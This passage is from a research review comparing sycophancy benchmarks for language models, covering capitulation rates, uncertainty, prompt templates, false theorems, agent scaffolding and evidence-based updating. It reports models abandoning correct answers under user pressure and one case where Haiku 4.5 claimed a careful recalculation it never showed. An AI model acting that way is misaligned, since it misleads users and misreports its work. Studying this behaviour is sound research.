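Huang and Zhang tested three opinions of different strengths and three polite challenges, and compared how ten of the models ranked under each. The three opinions produced similar rankings (average correlation 0.82), as did the three challenges (0.88). But the correlation between opinion rankings and challenge rankings was −0.01, so knowing which models gave way to an opinion didn't help predict which gave way to a challenge. The same pattern appeared with 80 new stories and reworded opinions and challenges.

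The two kinds of ranking agreed much more closely when the models had to answer yes or no, with a correlation of 0.65. Part of that agreement arose because the models became more likely to say "no" under pressure, whatever the question. Counting only the questions phrased so that changing the verdict meant saying "yes" lowered the correlation to 0.34.

#### What the results say about size

Anthropic sells Opus as the most capable of these three tiers, Sonnet as the middle one and Haiku as the smallest. Under the bare challenge, Haiku 4.5 moved most, Sonnet 5 moved a little and Opus 5 didn't move, which looks like a benefit of size. But under the opinion, Sonnet 5 moved almost twice as much as Haiku 4.5. A researcher who tested only one of these lines would rank Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 differently depending on which line they chose.

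Neither conclusion would be safe, because Anthropic doesn't disclose the models' sizes and Haiku 4.5 belongs to an earlier generation than the other two. Reasoning settings also differed. Nine of the 11 models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned at a low setting, and GPT-6 Astra always reasons. When shown the opinion, Gemini 3.1 Pro moved about 5 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite moved 13. They belong to the same generation, but only Pro was reasoning, so its smaller shift could come from size, reasoning or other training. The same factors could explain why GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in just 2 of 24,000 replays.

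Switching reasoning on might change both how often these models give in to pushback and how they rank against each other. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that writing a chain of thought lowered sycophancy in most of its comparisons, but not all.

#### Corrections and capitulations on arithmetic

The arithmetic problems have correct answers, so they can separate recovery from capitulation. Each problem describes a small program with two counters. In every round, the program adds the second counter to the first if the first is even and subtracts it if the first is odd, then applies simple rules to keep both within bounds. The model has to say whether the first counter ends above or below a given number. Six of the models took this test.

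Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to pushback by checking its work. It abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 percentage points after the opinion and 65 after the challenge. It wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies when nobody objected, but in 70–91% after four of the six polite lines, and roughly 85–94% of those replies reached the correct answer. Much of the improvement therefore came from extra test-time compute, which the model might have used on its first attempt if reasoning had been on.

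The user's opinion raised Haiku 4.5's answer-change rate by about 70 percentage points, and the model abandoned correct answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. In one replay, it had correctly answered that the counter ended below 93.5. After the user disagreed, it claimed to recalculate carefully but showed no work, and it answered that the counter had reached 94, when the true value was 87.

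The opinion shifted GPT-5 mini's answers more than any other model's on the moral stories, but barely shifted them on arithmetic. A ranking based on moral questions is therefore a poor guide to which model will keep a correct calculation. The arithmetic evidence is narrow, since every problem uses the same kind of program.

### Unequal questions and uncertain answers

A model's capitulation rate is the share of its correct answers that it gives up under pushback, and for a stronger model those answers usually include harder questions. Suppose a large model correctly answers 60 easy questions and 30 hard ones, then gives up 5% of the easy answers and 30% of the hard ones. It loses 12 of 90, or 13%. A small model correctly answers only the 60 easy questions and gives up 6 of them, or 10%. The small model has the lower overall rate, but on the 60 questions both models answered correctly, it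 gave up 6 answers and the large model gave up 3.

Comparing the models only on questions that both first answered correctly fixes this, but it leaves out the 30 hard questions that only the large model first answered correctly. A user of the large model also cares whether it keeps those answers under pushback, so both figures are useful.

#### Yielding when certain and when uncertain

A model may also give way because it wasn't sure of its answer, which is different from wanting to please the user. To separate the two, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, developed a test called MUSE. They asked each of six open models every question 100 times, and GPT-5.4 50 times, then measured how much the answers varied with the entropy

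H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of samples that gave a particular answer. H is 0 if every sample gave the same answer and 1 if the samples split evenly between two answers. In a separate conversation, the model chose from four options. The user then suggested a fifth, which was always wrong, and the model could keep its choice or switch.

The next table shows how often models switched on 789 business questions (300 for GPT-5.4).

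| Model | All questions | When certain (H = 0) | When uncertain (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 10.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.5% | 14.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 13.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44.3% | 40.4% | 61.3% |

GPT-5.4's overall switch rate was about 6 points higher than Gemma's, but the two models switched almost equally often on questions where they were certain. GPT-5.4's overall rate was higher because it was uncertain more often and switched more often when uncertain. Reporting only the overall rates would make this look like a difference in sycophancy.

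Qwen2.5 switched answers on 40% of the questions where it had seemed certain, so uncertainty doesn't explain every switch. Guo and colleagues call this pure sycophancy and attribute it to training on human feedback, but their experiment can't confirm the cause because they didn't test the models before that training. Certainty is also only an estimate here, since a model with a 1% chance of giving a different answer would still give the same one 100 times in a row about 37% of the time. The switch rates don't measure capitulation exactly, because they include switches from one wrong answer to another. They also leave out recovery, because the suggested option was always wrong.

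SycoLens supports the general finding. Huang and Zhang sampled each moral verdict 21 times. Both the opinion and the challenge moved models nearly 40 points more on stories where the samples were closely divided than on stories where the samples all agreed. Unanimous stories were much more common, though, so they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the most easily moved models. A test with more borderline questions would therefore make the same model look more sycophantic.

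### Confounded templates

Small details of the scripted objection can also change the results. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested commercial models with objections of four strengths, from plain disagreement to a made-up citation. The objection came either after the model's answer or in the same message as the question. On mathematics problems, they reported a sycophancy rate of 61.75% when the objection came with the question and 56.52% when it came after the answer, and attributed the difference to timing.

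Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found another difference between the two versions. At the two weakest strengths, the early objection named a rival answer, but the later one only said that the model was wrong. They added a later objection that also named an answer and tested it on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Naming an answer raised the share of responses that matched the user's claim by 14 to 49 percentage points across five combinations of model and question format. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five combinations.

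The audit shows that SycEval's comparison can't isolate the effect of timing. The audit doesn't show how much of the published gap came from naming, because Gupta and colleagues tested different models and the gap combined results from all four strengths of rebuttal.

They also found that changing the prompt template can alter comparisons between models. Automatic scoring usually requires an instruction about the answer's format, such as to reply with one letter. Moving this instruction from the objection to the original question raised capitulation by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B, which shifted the difference between the two models by about 27 points. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, so its position may not account for the whole shift.

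Those figures come from 36 questions that both models first answered correctly. On all 42 that Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly, its increase was only 14.3 points, so adding six questions noticeably changed the result.

Testing each question only once can hide capitulation. If a model gives in 20% of the time, its most probable response is still to keep its answer, so a test that always takes the most probable response would measure a rate of zero. Gupta and colleagues sampled 20 responses per question for this reason.

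### Why a weak model can look firm

GPT-3.5 may have resisted wrong hints on hard arithmetic only because it couldn't build an argument for them, and a lack of ability can distort other tests in the same way. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* describes a test made of automatically generated mathematics problems that contradict themselves, where the proper response is to point out the contradiction. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, showed sycophantic behaviour on 36.03% of them. When the researchers excluded problems beyond the model's competence, the rate rose to 70.24%.

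The rate can double even if the number of sycophantic responses stays the same. If none of the excluded responses were sycophantic, the two figures imply that the researchers excluded about 49% of the problems. A model that gets lost in a long problem may give up or make an unrelated mistake, and a test may count either as resisting the user.

Counting only the problems each model can handle can reverse a comparison. Suppose a strong model can handle 80 of 100 contradictory problems and accepts the false premise in 40 of those, while a weak model can handle 30 and accepts it in 24 of those. The strong model accepts the false premise more often across all 100 problems (40% versus 24%), but less often across the problems each model can handle (50% versus 80%).

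#### False theorems

Lack of ability can also make a model look *more* sycophantic, depending on how researchers score its failures. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used a language model to turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false theorems. An expert checked and refined them, leaving 504. The researchers asked ten models to prove the theorems and counted a response as sycophantic if it missed the flaw and offered a proof. Five of the ten models appear here.

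| Model | Original problems solved | False theorems "proved" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.4% | 70.2% |

Models that solved more of the original problems generally accepted fewer false theorems (correlation −0.62). But DeepSeek-V3.1 solved more problems than GPT-OSS-120B and accepted over twice as many false theorems. The two Qwen models offer the best comparison of sizes because they are from the same generation and both reason before answering. The larger one's rate of accepting false theorems was 9.5 points higher, a difference too large to attribute to chance with 504 problems.

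All ten models accepted more false theorems when they had failed to solve the original problem. On questions that asked for proofs, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of false theorems when it had failed the original and 21.5% when it had solved it. Missing an error therefore counts against a model in this test, even if the model would have contradicted the user had it noticed the error. Excluding unsolved problems lowers every model's rate here, whereas excluding problems beyond GPT-5.2's competence raised its rate in the test with contradictory problems.

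Differences in problem-solving ability don't explain why the larger Qwen model did worse. When each model was given false versions of proof problems it had solved in their original form, Qwen3-235B accepted 55.6% of them and Qwen3-4B accepted 43.8%. The comparison is uncertain because, judging from the published percentages, each model had solved only about 50 problems, and the two models hadn't solved the same ones.

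Petrov and colleagues also tried prompting models to check whether a problem was valid before solving it. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34.1 points, which moved it from the worst of the ten models to one of the best. Its poor result with the ordinary prompt therefore wasn't mainly due to a lack of ability. The false claim was part of the original request in these tests, so they measure deference rather than capitulation.

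### Whether agent scaffolding raises capitulation

An agent's scaffolding is the software and prompts around a model that let it use tools, review its work and respond to feedback over many steps. Each step gives the model another chance to abandon a correct answer or notice a wrong one.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) argues that scaffolding makes sycophancy worse. Jittham asked six older models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the user then asked "Are you sure?", the models changed 4–11% of their answers. When the user asserted the opposite answer, they changed 15.5–34%. The experiment used a few fixed follow-up prompts, with no tools or memory, so it tested only one part of what an agent does.

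Jittham reports how often models abandoned correct answers as a share of all reviews, including those a model got wrong at first. Dividing that share by the model's first-answer accuracy gives the capitulation rate, which is the share of initially correct answers it abandoned.

| Model | First answers correct | Correct answers abandoned, of all reviews | Capitulation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 73.5% | 18.0% | 24% |
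| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 13.0% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.5% | 14.5% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59.0% | 24.0% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.0% | 19.5% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.5% | 27.5% | 53% |

Jittham notes that o3, a reasoning model, abandoned more correct answers than GPT-4.1. Most of that difference disappears in the last column, because o3 had more correct answers to begin with. In the Anthropic and DeepSeek pairs, the model he classes as a reasoning model gave in much less often.

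These recalculated rates depend on inconsistent figures. A review is either genuine or fake, so every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On average, the models abandoned correct answers on 19.4% of reviews and corrected wrong ones on about 6%. That should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3 points. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the study is weak evidence about how much harm the pressure did.

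BrokenMath suggests the opposite. Petrov and colleagues had Qwen3-4B repeatedly check and revise its own proof, which lowered its sycophancy rate by 12.5 percentage points, from 55.6% to 43.1%. The same loop lowered Qwen3-235B's rate by 7.6 points. Having each model choose the best of four attempts lowered the rate by 5.4 points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger.

The two studies don't really conflict, because Jittham added a user who disagreed, while Petrov and colleagues added steps in which the model checked its own work. In Jittham's study too, accuracy partly recovered when the models listed reasons for and against their answer instead of facing a user who contradicted them. The evidence so far suggests that repeated objections make models give in, and that scaffolding without such objections can reduce sycophancy.

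Another risk of scaffolding is that an agent builds on its own earlier output. Petrov and colleagues edited conversations so that a false theorem appeared to be the model's own suggestion, then asked for a proof. Sycophancy rose by up to 15.6 points compared with the ordinary test.

### The cost of never changing an answer

Whether a model does better by never changing its answers depends on what the user says. If Model Y never changed an answer, its accuracy would stay at 80% after bare objections instead of falling to 76%. But suppose the user supplies a reliable reference, and a model that uses it fixes 60% of its wrong answers. That model's accuracy would rise from 80% to 92%, while a model that never changed an answer would stay at 80%.

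Some models that resist pushback seem less open to good information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim about the answer, from either the user or a source described as trustworthy. For half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the claim was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the claim came from the trustworthy source, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5.

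Opus 5 looks much better at resisting users but much worse at learning from textbooks and experts. It may simply hold its answers more strongly, which would reduce the influence of any claim. Sonnet 5's 98% adoption rate isn't ideal either, since half of the claims it adopted were wrong. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model should be judged by the support it had for changing its answer, because it can't know in advance which claims are true.

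Efforts to reduce sycophancy can also make models less receptive to reliable sources. When Shapira and colleagues used prompts that warned models against deferring to the user, the models also adopted fewer claims from trustworthy sources, which the prompts didn't mention. When they removed a tiny set of parameters that supported sycophancy from open models, corrections from reliable sources also had less effect. Sycophancy and responsiveness to reliable sources therefore seem to share some mechanisms.

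In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. After the first answer, the user either suggested a wrong answer or supplied a note with relevant evidence. The researchers measured how often the suggestion made models abandon correct answers and how often the note led them to correct wrong ones. They then trained the models to resist the suggestion.

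On fact-checking questions, this training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's capitulation rate by 32.9 points, but it also lowered by 53.7 points the rate at which the model corrected its wrong answers when given evidence. By the formula, such a model would do better with users who are guessing and worse with users who provide sources.

The trade-off doesn't always occur. On questions about lesser-known people and things, the same training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's capitulation rate by 41.9 points and raised its rate of evidence-based correction by 9.6 points. Across the three models on which the training worked, Ma and colleagues counted a trade-off in 9 of 12 cases, though their count includes some small losses. The training failed on Qwen3-8B, which had the lowest capitulation rate of the four models before training and a higher rate on every question set afterward.

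Training models both to resist unsupported pushback and to update on evidence worked better for most models. It improved both on three of the four sets for Llama-3.1-8B, but on only one for Qwen3-8B. Developers can therefore teach a model, at least in part, to tell evidence from insistence, but a falling capitulation rate doesn't show that the model has learned this.

### What a fair comparison must report

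The basic data are four counts for each model: answers that stayed correct, answers that stayed wrong, capitulations and recoveries. Anyone can calculate A, c, r and accuracy after pushback from these. Researchers should give the counts for each kind of pushback and for a control without it, over repeated runs. A fair comparison should also report:

- Results on the questions that all the models first answered correctly, next to results on each model's own full set of correct answers.
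- How consistently each model answered before the pushback, with separate rates for answers it held firmly and answers it didn't.
- The exact wording of the objection, including whether it names a rival answer or gives evidence, and where the format instruction appears.
- How often each model could solve the underlying problem, and how the scoring treats failures that have nothing to do with the user.
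- How often good evidence leads the model to correct a wrong answer.
- Each model's reasoning setting, release date and parameter count, or the fact that its developer doesn't disclose the count.

A claim about size also requires comparing models from the same family at the same reasoning setting. Aamir and Bin Adil did this with Qwen and Llama models and found that recovery improved with size much more clearly than resistance to capitulation did.
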